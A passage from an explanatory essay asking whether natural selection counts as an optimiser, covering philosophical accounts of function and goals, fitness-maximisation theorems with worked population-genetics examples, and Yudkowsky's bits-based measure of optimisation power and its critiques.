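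The evolution of eyes fits his description well. Nobody could have listed in advance the mutations that gave four lineages of chitons their sight, but a biologist could have predicted that better light-sensing would often help an animal in a well-lit habitat. The test also favours some goals over others. Suppose four of 16 fish populations live in dark caves and have lost their eyes. Under the hypothesis that evolution aims at eyes, the message has to list the four exceptions, which takes about 11 bits because there are 1,820 ways to choose four populations from 16. Under the hypothesis that evolution keeps eyes where they help reproduction, someone who already knows which populations live in the dark needs no list.

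### Does natural selection have beliefs?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett built a theory of explanation on a similar idea. von Bülow (2014), in *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances*, sets out the three stances that Dennett thinks we can take towards a system:

- *The physical stance* predicts what a thing will do from causes and effects.
- *The design stance* assumes that a thing has a function and is well suited to it. An archaeologist who finds the head of a hammer can infer the shape of the missing handle from the hole.
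- *The intentional stance* treats a thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. A driver who believes there is an obstacle ahead, and wants not to crash, will stop.

A more demanding stance is justified only if it makes prediction much easier. We can say that an oxygen atom is eager to complete its electron shell, but we can predict its behaviour almost as easily from the physical stance.

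Dennett argues that natural selection has to be understood from the intentional stance. Some ground-nesting birds pretend to have a broken wing when a predator comes near, which lures it away from the chicks. There is a good reason for this behaviour, but the bird need not understand it. Dennett writes that Mother Nature recognised the reason, by which he means that nobody did.

Von Bülow objects that the idea of belief adds nothing to the explanation. If we say that Mother Nature "believes" that good eyesight helps a population to reproduce, the belief could be false only if animals with worse eyesight did better through luck, which he thinks is astronomically unlikely in large numbers over many generations. The facts about eyesight then explain everything that the belief was supposed to explain. He understates the role of luck, since a single new copy of a gene with a 2 per cent advantage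 usually disappears. But his conclusion still holds, because drift explains the loss and calling it a mistaken belief adds nothing.

He also rejects the design stance, because nobody and nothing designed natural selection. If we said that natural selection's function is to improve reproduction simply because that is what it does, then anything that regularly has an effect would have that effect as its function. This is the trivial-target objection again.

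His alternative is a selection stance, which needs weaker assumptions than the design stance. We treat a process as persistently selecting for some quality and whatever promotes it, and we assume that the process makes progress in the long run. Selecting here means filtering, which requires no chooser. In evolution, the quality is the ability to reproduce. To find out what promotes it, we still have to ask, for example, how a broken-wing display affects a predator. This may require the intentional stance, but we take that stance towards the animals, not towards evolution.

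This proposal describes natural selection accurately without inventing an agent, but it is too broad. Von Bülow applies it to antibodies and to learning by reward and punishment, which are plausible cases, but also to sieving sand and, tentatively, to the growth of disorder in a closed system, where the "selected" quality would be stability or likelihood. He says that his attempts at a formal framework have not got very far. More recently, *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) attempts a general theory, giving a recipe for cumulative selection in which Lewontin's three conditions are one special case. The recipe is meant to include long-lived clones and whole branches of the tree of life, which Arthur says adapt without populations or reproduction. Requiring selection to be cumulative would at least exclude a single pass through a sieve.

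### There because of what it does

The philosopher Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that a trait has a function if it is there because of what it does. Eyes are for seeing because they let animals see, and seeing explains why animals have them. This looks like backward causation, since an eye has to exist before it can see.

*Biological functions are causes, not effects* (García-Valdecasas and Deacon, 2024) describes the most widely accepted solution, Karen Neander and Ruth Millikan's theory of selected effects. In this theory, the function of a trait is the effect that led selection to favour earlier traits of the same type. A fish has eyes because seeing helped its ancestors leave offspring with eyes. The seeing that explains the fish's eyes therefore happened before the fish existed.

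The best explanation of how a process can have something like a goal that nothing represents is that earlier versions of the outcome helped to produce later ones. An optician grinds a lens because she expects it to focus light, and her expectation has to represent the focusing because it hasn't happened yet. In natural selection, earlier lenses had already focused light slightly less well, and this affected which genes the next generation inherited, so no description of the outcome is needed. This is also why selection has no foresight, since an effect that no earlier variant produced cannot have influenced which genes were inherited.

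The theory also accounts for malfunction, which was a serious problem for Nagel's definition. An eye with a clouded lens is still for seeing, because of what eyes did in the animal's ancestors.

Wright's formula is too broad unless it refers to selection. A rock in a stream might deflect the current that would otherwise carry it away. The rock is there because it deflects water, but that is not its function. Cases like this are standard objections to Wright. The theory of selected effects excludes them because the rock did not descend from earlier rocks that out-reproduced their rivals by deflecting water.

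García-Valdecasas and Deacon list further objections. One is that William Harvey worked out what the heart does two centuries before Darwin, so he can't have needed to know about selection. The best reply is that he discovered the function without knowing what made it a function. Another objection is that, under the theory, a useful new mutation has no function in the first animal that carries it. That is odd if we want to know how the animal works, but expected if we want to know why the trait is there, because usefulness can explain a trait's spread but not its first appearance. A third objection is that the theory might give the remaining eye tissue of blind cavefish the function of seeing. Godfrey-Smith avoids this by counting only the effects that explain why selection has recently maintained a trait.

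García-Valdecasas and Deacon's main objection is that natural selection does no physical work. They argue that it is a passive filter and depends on organisms that can already survive and reproduce. They would define function by the work an organism does now to resist its own decay. This may better explain what keeps an animal alive, but a filter can explain a great deal when its output is copied and filtered again. Without the step that keeps the best string, Dawkins's weasel program would have done the same copying but almost certainly never have produced the phrase.

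Wright's formula applies to eyes and not to evolution itself. Eyes exist because they see, but evolution does not exist because it produces eyes.

### The tests applied

| Test | Evolution of eyes | Rock in a field | Coin that always lands heads | Thermostat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It searches, using an objective stored inside it | No | No | No | No, it has a setting but runs no search |
| The objective is readable from the mechanism | Yes for fitness; for eyes, only with much knowledge of the habitat and the animal | No | Yes, if both faces are heads | Yes, from the dial and the wiring |
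| Naming a goal gives the shortest description | Yes, for anyone who cannot trace every mutation | No | No | Only for someone who does not know the wiring |
| It is there because of what it does | Yes, for the eyes | No | Only if someone made it to land heads | Yes, someone installed it to control the temperature |

Each test excludes the ordinary rock, so requiring representation is not the only way to rule out trivial targets. The tests give different results for the coin and the thermostat because the description-length test depends on what an observer gains by mentioning a goal, while Wright's depends on why the thing exists. A cheat's coin therefore fails the description-length test but passes Wright's.

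### Eyes or fitness?

The evolution of eyes does best in the table when the supposed goal is fitness and eyes are only a means to it. Von Bülow calls a trait such as good eyesight derivatively good, because it aids survival, which aids reproduction. Selection can therefore favour smaller eyes in a dark cave while still ultimately favouring fitness.

Derivative goals can also be indeterminate. In von Bülow's example, good eyesight first mattered to a population mainly for avoiding predators and later mattered more for choosing mates. During the transition, there may have been no single purpose for which selection favoured it.

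Organisms do not represent fitness as a goal either. Hubinger and colleagues observe that plants follow rules of thumb that evolution has selected, and that humans, who do plan, mostly don't care how common their genes are. Some people decide not to have children. A person can therefore represent and pursue a goal that conflicts with fitness, even though selection for fitness helps explain why people can plan at all.

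Choosing fitness as the goal does not bring back the trivial target, because fitness means expected rather than actual success. A biologist can estimate fitness in advance, for instance by measuring how fast two strains of bacteria divide when grown separately, and still be wrong about which strain takes over when they are mixed.

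## Is there anything that natural selection maximises?

Fitness is the best candidate so far for something that evolution is directed towards, and textbooks on animal behaviour often state outright that natural selection maximises it. Most population geneticists, who study how the frequencies of genes change, doubt this. The philosopher Jonathan Birch (2016), in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, separates four claims that biologists make in similar words:

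| | Where populations settle | How populations change |
|---|---|---|
| Mean fitness | A population is stable exactly when its mean fitness is at a peak | Selection reliably raises mean fitness |
| Individual fitness | A population is stable exactly when every organism has the fittest traits available to it | Selection reliably moves a population towards that state |

None of these claims implies any of the others, as Birch argues in the companion article *Fitness maximization*. For example, a population's fitness could increase reliably but stop before reaching a local maximum.

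### One gene with fixed fitnesses

Both claims about mean fitness hold in a simple case. People carry two copies of each gene. One version of a gene for haemoglobin, S, protects against malaria when a person has one copy, but two copies cause sickle-cell anaemia. Suppose that where malaria is common, people with no copy of S have a fitness of 0.9, people with one copy have 1, and people with two copies have 0.2. If q is the share of S among all copies of the gene and people mate at random, its share in the next generation is

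q′ = q(1 − 0.8q) / w̄,

where w̄ is the mean fitness, 0.9(1 − q)² + 2q(1 − q) + 0.2q². If S starts at 1 per cent, the population changes as follows:

| Generation | Share of S | Mean fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.902 |
| 10 | 2.4% | 0.904 |
| 20 | 5.0% | 0.908 |
| 30 | 7.7% | 0.910 |
| Eventually | 11.1% | 0.911 |

Mean fitness rises in every generation until it reaches the highest value possible for any frequency of S. If S starts above 11.1 per cent, it becomes rarer, and mean fitness rises to the same peak.

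Selection may raise mean fitness only to a local peak. Suppose a gene has versions A and B, with fitnesses of 1 for AA, 0.8 for AB and 1.2 for BB. B takes over only if it starts as more than one third of the copies. Below that share, most copies of B are in the less fit AB animals, so B disappears and mean fitness settles at 1, although 1.2 was possible.

These results assume random mating, selection that acts only through survival, and fitnesses that don't depend on the rest of the population. Birch warns that they no longer hold in general if any of these assumptions fails. Even when the results hold, the claims about individuals can be false. At the sickle-cell peak, only about 20 per cent of people have the fittest combination. Another 79 per cent have no protection from malaria, and about 1 per cent have anaemia. Selection can't make everyone resistant, because when both parents have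 one copy of S, some of their children inherit none and some inherit two.

### The Price equation and Fisher's theorem

The geneticist George Price found a more general way to describe such changes. Let z be any measurable trait, w the number of offspring an organism leaves, and Δ a change over one generation. A bar marks an average over the population. The Price equation is

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz).

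The covariance, Cov(w, z), measures the extent to which organisms with more of the trait leave more offspring. The last term is the average difference in the trait between parents and their offspring, with each parent weighted by its number of offspring. The equation holds regardless of why some organisms leave more offspring.

Now let the trait be fitness itself. If offspring have exactly the same fitness as their parents, the last term is zero. The covariance of fitness with itself is its variance, so

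Δw̄ = Var(w) / w̄.

A variance cannot be negative, so mean fitness cannot fall. In an asexual population with equal numbers of the earlier types A and B, with fitnesses of 1.02 and 1.00, the variance is 0.0001 and mean fitness rises from 1.0100 to about 1.0101. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) derives the same result and stresses that it holds only without mutation. If the whole population is type A, for example, mean fitness falls when some offspring mutate into B.

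The statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher had published a similar result in 1930 and called it the fundamental theorem of natural selection. He stated that fitness increases at a rate equal to the genetic variance in fitness, and compared the theorem to the second law of thermodynamics. Many readers thought he was claiming that mean fitness always rises. That is false, and Fisher himself later constructed a case in which it falls. *Fisher's 'fundamental theorem' made clear* (Price, 1972) showed that the theorem describes only part of the change in mean fitness.

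To separate that part, give each version i of a gene an average effect on fitness, βᵢ, chosen so that adding up the effects of an organism's genes predicts its fitness as closely as possible. With one gene and two copies per organism, and with pᵢ as the share of version i, mean fitness is 2Σpᵢβᵢ. The total change from one generation to the next is

2Σ(pᵢ′βᵢ′ − pᵢβᵢ).

Fisher's theorem covers only

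2Σ(pᵢ′ − pᵢ)βᵢ,

which is the change there would have been if the shares had changed and the effects had not. This part equals the additive genetic variance (the variance that the βs account for) divided by w̄, so it is never negative. Fisher attributed the rest of the change to the environment, by which he meant climate, crowding and other species, but also the other genes in the population. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* (2026) obtains the same split from a general rule for dividing up a change in any average.

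Fisher had a good reason to set the total aside. A population that grew by 2 per cent a generation for a thousand generations would become about 400 million times larger, and one that shrank at that rate would die out. Mean fitness therefore has to stay close to replacement over long periods. *Wright's adaptive landscape versus Fisher's fundamental theorem* (2011) explains that Fisher called the environmental part "deterioration" because it usually cancels most of the gain from selection. *The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022) proves that the cancellation is exact if fitness is measured relative to the population's average. This follows from the choice of units, since average relative fitness is always 1.

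### A population that selects its way downhill

A standard game shows how large the environmental part can be. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Two cooperators get 3 points each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose that asexual animals meet in random pairs, inherit their parent's strategy and leave as many offspring as they score points. If d is the share of defectors, then

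- a cooperator's fitness is 3(1 − d);
- a defector's fitness is 5(1 − d) + d;
- mean fitness is 3 − d − d².

A defector always leaves 2 − d more offspring than a cooperator, so defectors spread at every step. Mean fitness falls at every step because d is rising:

| Generation | Share of defectors | Mean fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 2.99 |
| 4 | 7% | 2.92 |
| 8 | 42% | 2.40 |
| 10 | 75% | 1.70 |
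| 12 | 97% | 1.09 |

A population of cooperators has a mean fitness of 3, and once a few defectors appear, selection alone takes it down to 1.

Fisher's theorem still holds here. When half the animals are defectors, cooperators leave 1.5 offspring and defectors leave 3, so mean fitness is 2.25. In the next generation, two thirds are defectors. If the fitness of each type had stayed the same, the mean would now be 2.5. The theorem predicts this gain of 0.25, which equals the variance in fitness divided by mean fitness (0.5625/2.25). But there are now fewer cooperators to exploit, so cooperators leave 1 offspring, defectors leave about 2.33, and the actual mean is 1.89. The environmental part of the change is the drop from 2.5 to 1.89, a loss of 0.61.

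Price concluded that selection always improves a population's fitness for the conditions "that existed an instant earlier". Because those conditions keep changing, he thought mean fitness was about as likely to fall as to rise.

The biologist Alan Grafen thinks the theorem matters much more than this suggests. In *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* (2018), he argues that the partial gain is the right measure of what selection does, because selection has no foresight and a measure of it should leave out consequences that arise after it has acted. He also gives a case in which part of the change has nothing to do with selection. If plants fertilise themselves, those with two different versions of a gene halve in number each generation. This can change the average height of the plants even when all of them are equally fit, and the same mechanism can change average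 fitness.

Birch had already rejected this measure, which Grafen had also accepted in earlier work, because selection often causes the changes that Fisher attributed to the environment. In the game, everyone does worse because selection has made defectors more common. The philosopher Samir Okasha has suggested describing the partial gain as the effect of selection in a constant environment. But if fitness depends on which types are common, selection changes the environment whenever it changes the population. Birch therefore concludes that the proposal only restates the simple cases in which mean fitness was already known to rise.

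Grafen's measure is the right one for identifying which variants selection favours now, but Birch's objection is decisive when we ask whether the population will end up fitter. *Natural selection maximizes Fisher information* (2009) instead interprets the partial gain as the information that genes capture about the environment. This interpretation has the same limit, because selection may be changing the conditions that the information describes.

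### Genes that work badly together

Mean fitness can also fall when organisms do not affect one another, because sex breaks up successful combinations of genes. Suppose each organism has a single copy of each gene, with fitness 1 if it carries A with B or a with b, and 0.5 if the pair is mismatched. The population starts with equal numbers of AB and ab. After one round of random mating with free shuffling of genes, a quarter of the offspring are mismatched, and mean fitness drops from 1 to 0.875.

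Neither gene changed in frequency in that example, so the shuffling could explain the whole loss. Birch describes Patrick Moran's 1964 model as a two-gene model in which mean fitness declines over time and the population settles far from any peak. This result is harder to dismiss, because selection is the only cause of changes in gene frequency in such models. A gene can spread because its present carriers do well, even though it will do harm in the combinations their offspring inherit.

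Other genes spread by biasing inheritance. In house mice, a stretch of chromosome called the t haplotype gets into most of the sperm of a male that has one copy, instead of the usual half, though males with two copies are usually sterile or die as embryos. A hypothetical milder version might get into 90 per cent of the sperm and eggs of animals with one copy, while reducing an animal's offspring by 20 per cent with one copy and 40 per cent with two. When rare, this gene would multiply by 2 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.44 each generation relative to the normal version. It would eventually replace the normal version completely, although every animal that carried it would be worse off.

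If the original population could have grown by 50 per cent a generation, the new one will shrink by 10 per cent a generation until it dies out. Biologists call it evolutionary suicide when selection spreads a trait that destroys the population. A Y chromosome that disabled all the sperm carrying an X would have a similar effect, because its carriers would have only sons and the population would eventually run out of females.

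Many models cannot represent this outcome. Smith, Doulcier and colleagues (2026), in *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models*, point out that models of relative fitness track the shares of different types and set the population size separately, so the number of organisms stays the same however low fitness falls.

### Would another measure of fitness work?

Selection may maximise something other than the average number of offspring. *The Importance of Population Growth and Regulation in Human Life History Evolution* reviews models in which selection maximises a definite quantity, such as the population growth rate when crowding has no effect. The quantity depends on what limits the population, and these models assume that an organism's fitness does not depend on which other types are common.

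Two reasonable measures, lifetime output and growth rate, can disagree even about a simple life cycle. Suppose one type of organism has 0.2 offspring a day and a daily death rate of 0.1, and another has rates of 0.4 and 0.2. Both leave two offspring in an average lifetime, but the first type grows at a rate of 0.1 a day and the second at 0.2. Smith and colleagues note that selection favours the faster-growing type after a disaster has left plenty of room.

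The average number of offspring is also misleading when the weather is uncertain. In a hypothetical annual plant, seeds can either germinate or lie dormant. Each germinating seed leaves six seeds in a good year and none in a drought, while 80 per cent of dormant seeds survive any year. If half of all years are droughts, a type whose seeds all germinate at once averages three seeds a year for each seed but dies out in the first drought. A type that germinates half its seeds averages only 1.9, but it multiplies by 3.4 in a good year and by 0.4 in a drought, so it grows by a factor of 1.36 over the two years. In this case selection favours the higher long-run growth rate over the higher yearly average.

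A biologist who specifies how a population lives can therefore often find a quantity that selection maximises, but that quantity need not measure how well the population is doing. In the prisoner's dilemma, the share of defectors rises steadily to its maximum while the population's mean fitness falls.

### Lizards that go round in circles

Some populations have no such ordering. Male side-blotched lizards have orange, blue or yellow throats. Orange-throated males are aggressive and take over territory from blue-throated males. Yellow-throated males look like females and slip into the orange-throated males' large territories to mate. Blue-throated males guard their mates closely enough to keep yellow-throated males away. The most common type therefore changes from orange to yellow to blue and back to orange over several years.

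The draft essay that denied evolution a written objective also argued from these lizards. Suppose some fixed score U rises each time one type replaces another. Then

U(orange) < U(yellow) < U(blue) < U(orange),

which is impossible. Physicists make a similar distinction between forces. A ball rolling downhill follows the slope of a landscape, so its height keeps falling until it stops. A float in a circular artificial river can go round for ever, because pumps drive the water and no point on the circuit is the lowest.

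The argument avoids the trivial-target objection, which is that anyone can devise a score by which a process always improves, as long as the process never repeats a state. The throat colours do repeat, so no fixed score can keep rising throughout the cycle. The proof covers only throat colours, since other traits of the same lizards could be improving steadily during the cycle.

In a symmetrical model of the cycle, the average does not move at all. Let o, y and b be the shares of the three types, and let s measure how much their contests matter:

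- fitness of orange = 1 + s(b − y)
- fitness of yellow = 1 + s(o − b)
- fitness of blue = 1 + s(y − o)

The gains and losses cancel, so mean fitness is always 1. Males still differ in fitness, so selection can act. If s is 0.5 and 80 per cent of males are orange, 10 per cent yellow and 10 per cent blue, yellow males have a fitness of 1.35 and blue males 0.65.

The essay's critic replied by citing AlphaZero, which got much stronger by playing against itself, but self-play doesn't guarantee improvement. Another commenter pointed out that two neural networks can get caught in a loop when engineers train one to produce convincing fakes and the other to detect them. The first network finds a fake that fools the second, and the second learns to recognise it. The first then switches to another fake, and eventually the original one works again.

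Such loops show that optimising each side separately need not optimise the pair, and they are not evidence that the pair is getting better at anything. One can check for progress by bringing back an old opponent. A program that keeps beating its earlier versions has probably improved, and Lenski's group runs the same check by competing evolved bacteria against their revived ancestor. Orange lizards, by contrast, may be no better at keeping out yellow rivals than orange lizards were in the previous cycle. Yudkowsky, who calls evolution an optimisation process, accepts that one cannot interpret a population as optimising while it goes through such a cycle.

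### Do organisms act as if they were maximising fitness?

Behavioural ecologists are usually more interested in individuals than in averages. They model an animal as though it were choosing the behaviour that maximises its fitness, without supposing that it thinks about fitness. This approach works for the prisoner's dilemma. In a population of defectors, a lone cooperator would get 0 points rather than 1. Every animal is therefore already doing the best it can given what the others do, which economists call a Nash equilibrium.

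The sickle-cell case is harder because most people lack the fittest combination of genes even when the population is stable. The biologist Peter Hammerstein answers that such a population has stopped only temporarily, like a streetcar. If a mutation produced resistance to malaria without the risk of anaemia, it would spread and the population would move on. In his account, a population stops for good only at a Nash equilibrium. Birch agrees but adds that a population may never reach such a stop, because the right mutations have to occur before the environment changes.

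Grafen has tried to connect selection with individual maximising without relying on mutation. His mathematical project, Formal Darwinism, begins with a set of possible traits and asks which of them gives the highest expected relative fitness. He then proves that every individual has the best available trait exactly when two conditions hold:

- *No scope for selection*: no gene, real or hypothetical, would be expected to change in frequency.
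- *No potential for positive selection*: no available trait would be favoured if it appeared.

The proof assumes that inheritance is fair, that there is no mutation, that every organism faces the same problem, and that fitness does not depend on how common a trait is. Grafen later extended it to social behaviour using inclusive fitness.

Birch accepts the proof but denies that it concerns stable populations, and the sickle-cell example supports him in two ways. First, people still differ in fitness at the stable 11.1 per cent. A hypothetical gene that gave resistance without harm would spread, so there is scope for selection even though no real gene frequency is changing. Okasha and Cédric Paternotte have also drawn attention to this use of hypothetical genes. Second, if everyone had exactly one copy of S, everyone would have the best trait and both of Grafen's conditions would hold, but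 a quarter of the children would have no copy and another quarter would have two. With the fitnesses used above, mean fitness would drop from 1 to 0.775 in one generation.

Grafen has discussed cases like these and concedes that his treatment of them seems to contain "an element of evasion". In his companion article, Birch reads Grafen more sympathetically, as having defined a new kind of equilibrium at which individuals do maximise fitness. On this reading, the proof leaves open whether evolving populations tend to reach that equilibrium.

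### Should biologists assume that traits are optimal?

This matters in practice because biologists rarely know which genes underlie a behaviour. They assume they can explain it without knowing, which Grafen has called the phenotypic gambit. The assumption fails in the sickle-cell case, where someone who compared only the traits would wrongly predict that everyone in a malarial region should be resistant.

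Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin attacked the habit of treating traits as optimal in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979). They complained that biologists divided organisms into separate traits, invented a use for each one, and replaced any explanation that failed with another of the same kind. The spandrels of the title are the tapering spaces between the arches under the domes of St Mark's in Venice. Mosaics fit these spaces well, but the spaces exist because resting a dome on rounded arches creates them. Similarly, a trait may be a by-product of another trait, a result of drift, or a leftover from an ancestor's body plan.

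In 1990 Geoffrey Parker and John Maynard Smith defended optimality models by arguing that they do not test whether organisms are optimal. The biologist assumes that some quantity is at a maximum, specifies the animal's options and their costs, and derives a prediction. If the prediction fails, the biologist has probably misunderstood the options, the costs or the benefits. This is a good defence when someone can measure the options, costs and benefits independently. Otherwise it is open to Gould and Lewontin's complaint that a biologist can always save the assumption by revising the costs.

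Birch suggests treating the models as a source of hypotheses, which do not count as knowledge until someone checks that the genetics would have allowed the predicted result. This modest role suits the evidence, since the sickle-cell prediction looked plausible but was wrong for genetic reasons alone.

The blog series *What is computational neuroscience?* accepts optimisation as a useful idea for limited problems, such as how a nerve fibre can carry signals efficiently, but doubts that it suits whole organisms. Bees' colour vision and the colours of flowers are adapted to each other, so neither provided a fixed standard for the other. If the standard is simply reproduction, it applies equally to worms and humans and does not explain why their brains differ. The example of bees and flowers is strong, but the point about worms shows only that an objective cannot explain an outcome by itself.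 A hill-climbing program is still considered to be optimising even though it finds different peaks from different starting points.

### Is a moving standard enough?

If an optimiser must maximise one fixed quantity, then natural selection is not an optimiser in general. Selection can lower mean fitness in the prisoner's dilemma, and it follows no fixed ordering of throat colours in the lizards. A weaker requirement is that each step should move the population up an ordering that exists before the step. Selection tends to meet this requirement whenever there are heritable differences in fitness, because the fitnesses of the current variants define the ordering, although drift can still reverse any particular step.

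The weaker requirement is not trivial, since a biologist can measure those fitnesses and make a prediction that might fail. But it does not require the steps to be cumulative. Birch (2019), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Criterion for Improvement*, distinguishes using fitness to predict which genes will become more common from using it as a standard for judging whether organisms' traits have improved. Long-term adaptation requires successive steps to favour some of the same things.

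How often they do so depends on the trait. The advantage of an orange throat disappears within a few years as orange males become common. A clearer image can help an animal find food or avoid danger whether or not its neighbours see well, and the laws of optics do not change as eyes improve. Selection can therefore push eyes in much the same direction for hundreds of thousands of generations, as long as the animals stay in the light.

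## How is optimisation power measured?

An ordering can show that selection has moved a population upwards, but not how far, because it has ranks and no distances. The gap between third place and second may be huge or trivial. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, proposes measuring how improbable the result would have been if nothing had been optimising. His example is a Toyota Corolla, which contains roughly 10²⁹ atoms. Almost no arrangement of those atoms would be a vehicle of any kind. Better cars are possible, so the Corolla is not optimal, but he calls it optimised because it ranks above nearly everything else its atoms could have formed.

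### From a ranking to a number of bits

The calculation has three steps:

1. Rank the possible outcomes from best to worst.
2. Choose a baseline, and add up the baseline probabilities of the actual outcome and of every other outcome that ranks at least as high.
3. Take the base-2 logarithm of the total and change its sign.

If x is the actual outcome and p(y) is the baseline probability of outcome y, the optimisation power is

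OP(x) = −log₂ Σ p(y),

where the sum runs over every y at least as good as x.

Suppose there are eight equally likely outcomes and a process reaches the second best. Two of the eight are at least that good, so their total probability is 1/4 and the optimisation power is 2 bits. The best outcome would score 3 bits and the worst 0. If the best two outcomes each had a baseline probability of 1/32 instead, with the ranking unchanged, their total probability would be 1/16 and reaching the second best would score 4 bits.

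Each extra bit halves the probability of a result at least as good, so 20 bits corresponds to a probability of about one in a million. The formula also works for a continuous range of outcomes. In an example from Alex Altair's *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023), the outcomes are the numbers from 0 to 1, all equally likely, and lower numbers count as better. A result of 0.25 scores 2 bits, and only a result of exactly 0 scores infinitely many.

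The formula uses only an ordering, a baseline and an outcome, so the result doesn't depend on how the process reached the outcome. A planner who compares the consequences of every option gets 2 bits for reaching the second best of eight, and so does a program that makes blind changes and keeps the ones that help. We can therefore measure the optimisation power of natural selection without first deciding whether it has a goal. Altair's draft applies the measure to evolution in this way.

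The measure does not replace a definition of optimisation, because it allows trivial targets. A shuffled pack of cards scores about 226 bits if the preference ordering ranks its actual sequence above all others. One commenter compares optimisation power to length, since objects have lengths, but "a thing that has length" does not define an object.

The ordering also helps with the earlier problem that an isolated system's set of possible states never shrinks. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky imagines a switch that will save the world in one position and destroy it in the other. Someone who does not know the switch's position forces it into the one that saves the world. This removes one bit of disorder from the switch and, by the second law of thermodynamics, adds at least as much elsewhere, for example as heat. Total disorder has not fallen, but the outcome has improved because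 the ordering depends on the switch and not on the heat.

### Which baseline?

Take the asexual population described earlier, in which type A leaves 2 per cent more offspring than type B. Suppose that it has 10,000 members, that ten of them are A at the start, and that no mutation occurs. Many generations later, every member is A. If a larger share of A ranks higher, no outcome is better than this one, but the number of bits depends on the baseline:

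| Baseline | Probability that all are A | Optimisation power |
|---|---|---|
| A fair coin decides each organism's type | 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 10,000 bits |
| Every number of A from 0 to 10,000 is equally likely | 1 in 10,001 | 13.3 bits |
| Both types reproduce equally well until one dies out | 1 in 1,000 | 10 bits |
| Either type is equally likely to take over | 1 in 2 | 1 bit |

To measure what selection contributed, the right baseline is one in which both types reproduce equally well, because this removes A's advantage and changes nothing else. Each of the original organisms is then equally likely to become the ancestor of the whole population, so A, with ten of the 10,000 organisms, has a ten in 10,000 chance of taking over. The coin-flip baseline greatly exaggerates selection's contribution, because nearly all of its 10,000 bits come from inheritance: a population descended from one organism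 is uniform whichever type takes over.

People often adopt a baseline without noticing. A solution that looks obvious to a human does not seem impressive, even if a chimpanzee or a snail would hardly ever find it. Yudkowsky's explanation is that people take their own intelligence for granted and count only the improbability that remains.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) reviews the measure and possible alternatives, and much of the discussion below the post was about the baseline. One commenter pointed out that a taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert. A sensible baseline has to reflect this, but working out how probable a taco is in each place is already most of the work of finding out how hard it is to get one. On this view, taking the logarithm afterwards adds little.

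Another commenter objected that the measure depends on the observer's knowledge, not on the world. Someone who understood an optimiser completely would know what it was going to do, so it would seem to have no optimisation power. The reply was that the baseline describes what would happen without the optimiser. If a room has a 1 in 2,048 chance of becoming tidy by itself, a robot that tidies it has exerted 11 bits of optimisation power, however well its owner understands the robot. The number of bits goes up if the owner becomes surer that the room would have stayed untidy without the robot.

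This answers the objection that complete knowledge would abolish optimisation, but the number still depends on a claim about something that did not happen. The same reply suggests testing that claim by preparing the same messy room many times, sometimes with the robot and sometimes without it, and comparing the results.

The experiment requires knowing what to take away, which is not always clear. In a case discussed in the comments on the sequel, *Optimisation Measures* (2023), a friend drives you to the airport through streets you do not know. The baseline might be a friend who turns at random at each junction. You never expected your friend to drive like that, so to construct this baseline you have to remove the friend's competence from your beliefs while keeping the streets, the car and the traffic. You can do this only if you already know that the friend is the optimiser. The commenter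 concludes that the measure can be used to check optimisers one has already identified, but not to find them.

Natural selection is easier than the taxi ride in this respect, because biologists know which factor to remove. A simulation can give every genotype the same chance of reproducing and leave mutation and inheritance unchanged. Over long periods, though, this baseline becomes unrealistic, because harmful mutations would accumulate until the organisms could not survive, yet the simulation would still have them reproduce.

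### Allowing for luck

Type A took over in the example, but it could easily have died out. Each of the ten original copies has about a 4 per cent chance of spreading, so A takes over only about a third of the time. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel define the power of an action a as the average over the outcomes it may lead to:

OP(a) = Σ pₐ(x) OP(x),

where pₐ(x) is the probability of outcome x if someone takes the action. The same average can be applied to a process. The loss of A is the worst outcome and scores 0, so with the equal-reproduction baseline selection exerts about 1/3 × 10, or 3.3 bits, on average. Drift alone averages 0.01 bits, because it produces the 10-bit outcome only once in a thousand times.

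An average is also useful when a task is repeated. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* describes a machine that always solves a puzzle with eight equally likely states, scoring 3 bits each time. If it solves the puzzle twice, it scores 6 bits in total, although the machine is no stronger. The total measures how much optimisation has occurred, and the average per puzzle measures the machine's strength.

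A positive average does not show that any optimisation has taken place. The worst outcome scores 0 and every other outcome scores more, so a process that picks one of eight outcomes at random still averages 1.09 bits. A process's average has to be compared with the baseline's own average.

### Is it a p-value?

Yudkowsky presents the measure as part of Bayesian reasoning, in which highly optimised events are strong evidence that an optimiser was at work. A commenter replied that it looks more like a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if a given hypothesis is true. What a Bayesian needs is a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the actual result is with an optimiser and without one:

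likelihood ratio = P(x | optimiser) / P(x | no optimiser).

An outcome can have a positive optimisation score and still be evidence against the presence of an optimiser. Suppose that the only optimiser that might be present reaches the best of eight outcomes 99 per cent of the time, and otherwise reaches one of the other seven at random. If the second-best outcome occurs, it scores 2 bits, but its probability is 0.14 per cent with the optimiser and 12.5 per cent without it, so it is strong evidence that the optimiser was absent. In the commenter's own example, an optimiser is known to exert at least 100 bits, so a 10-bit result counts against its presence, even though chance would do that well only once in 1,024 attempts.

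The commenter allowed that the measure works if an optimiser is equally likely to exert any number of bits. Suppose that the outcomes form a continuous range and the possible optimiser is equally likely to exert any amount from 0 to 100 bits. The likelihood ratio for a result of b bits is then

2ᵇ / (100 ln 2) ≈ 2ᵇ / 69.

Each extra bit doubles the evidence for an optimiser, as Yudkowsky intended. But a 10-bit result favours an optimiser by only about 15 to 1, and a result below about 6 bits is evidence against one.

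The objection is right about inference, but the measure still describes how high an outcome ranks in the ordering. As with active information, a large number of bits is evidence against the baseline, but it doesn't identify what caused the improvement.

### Adding strength of preference

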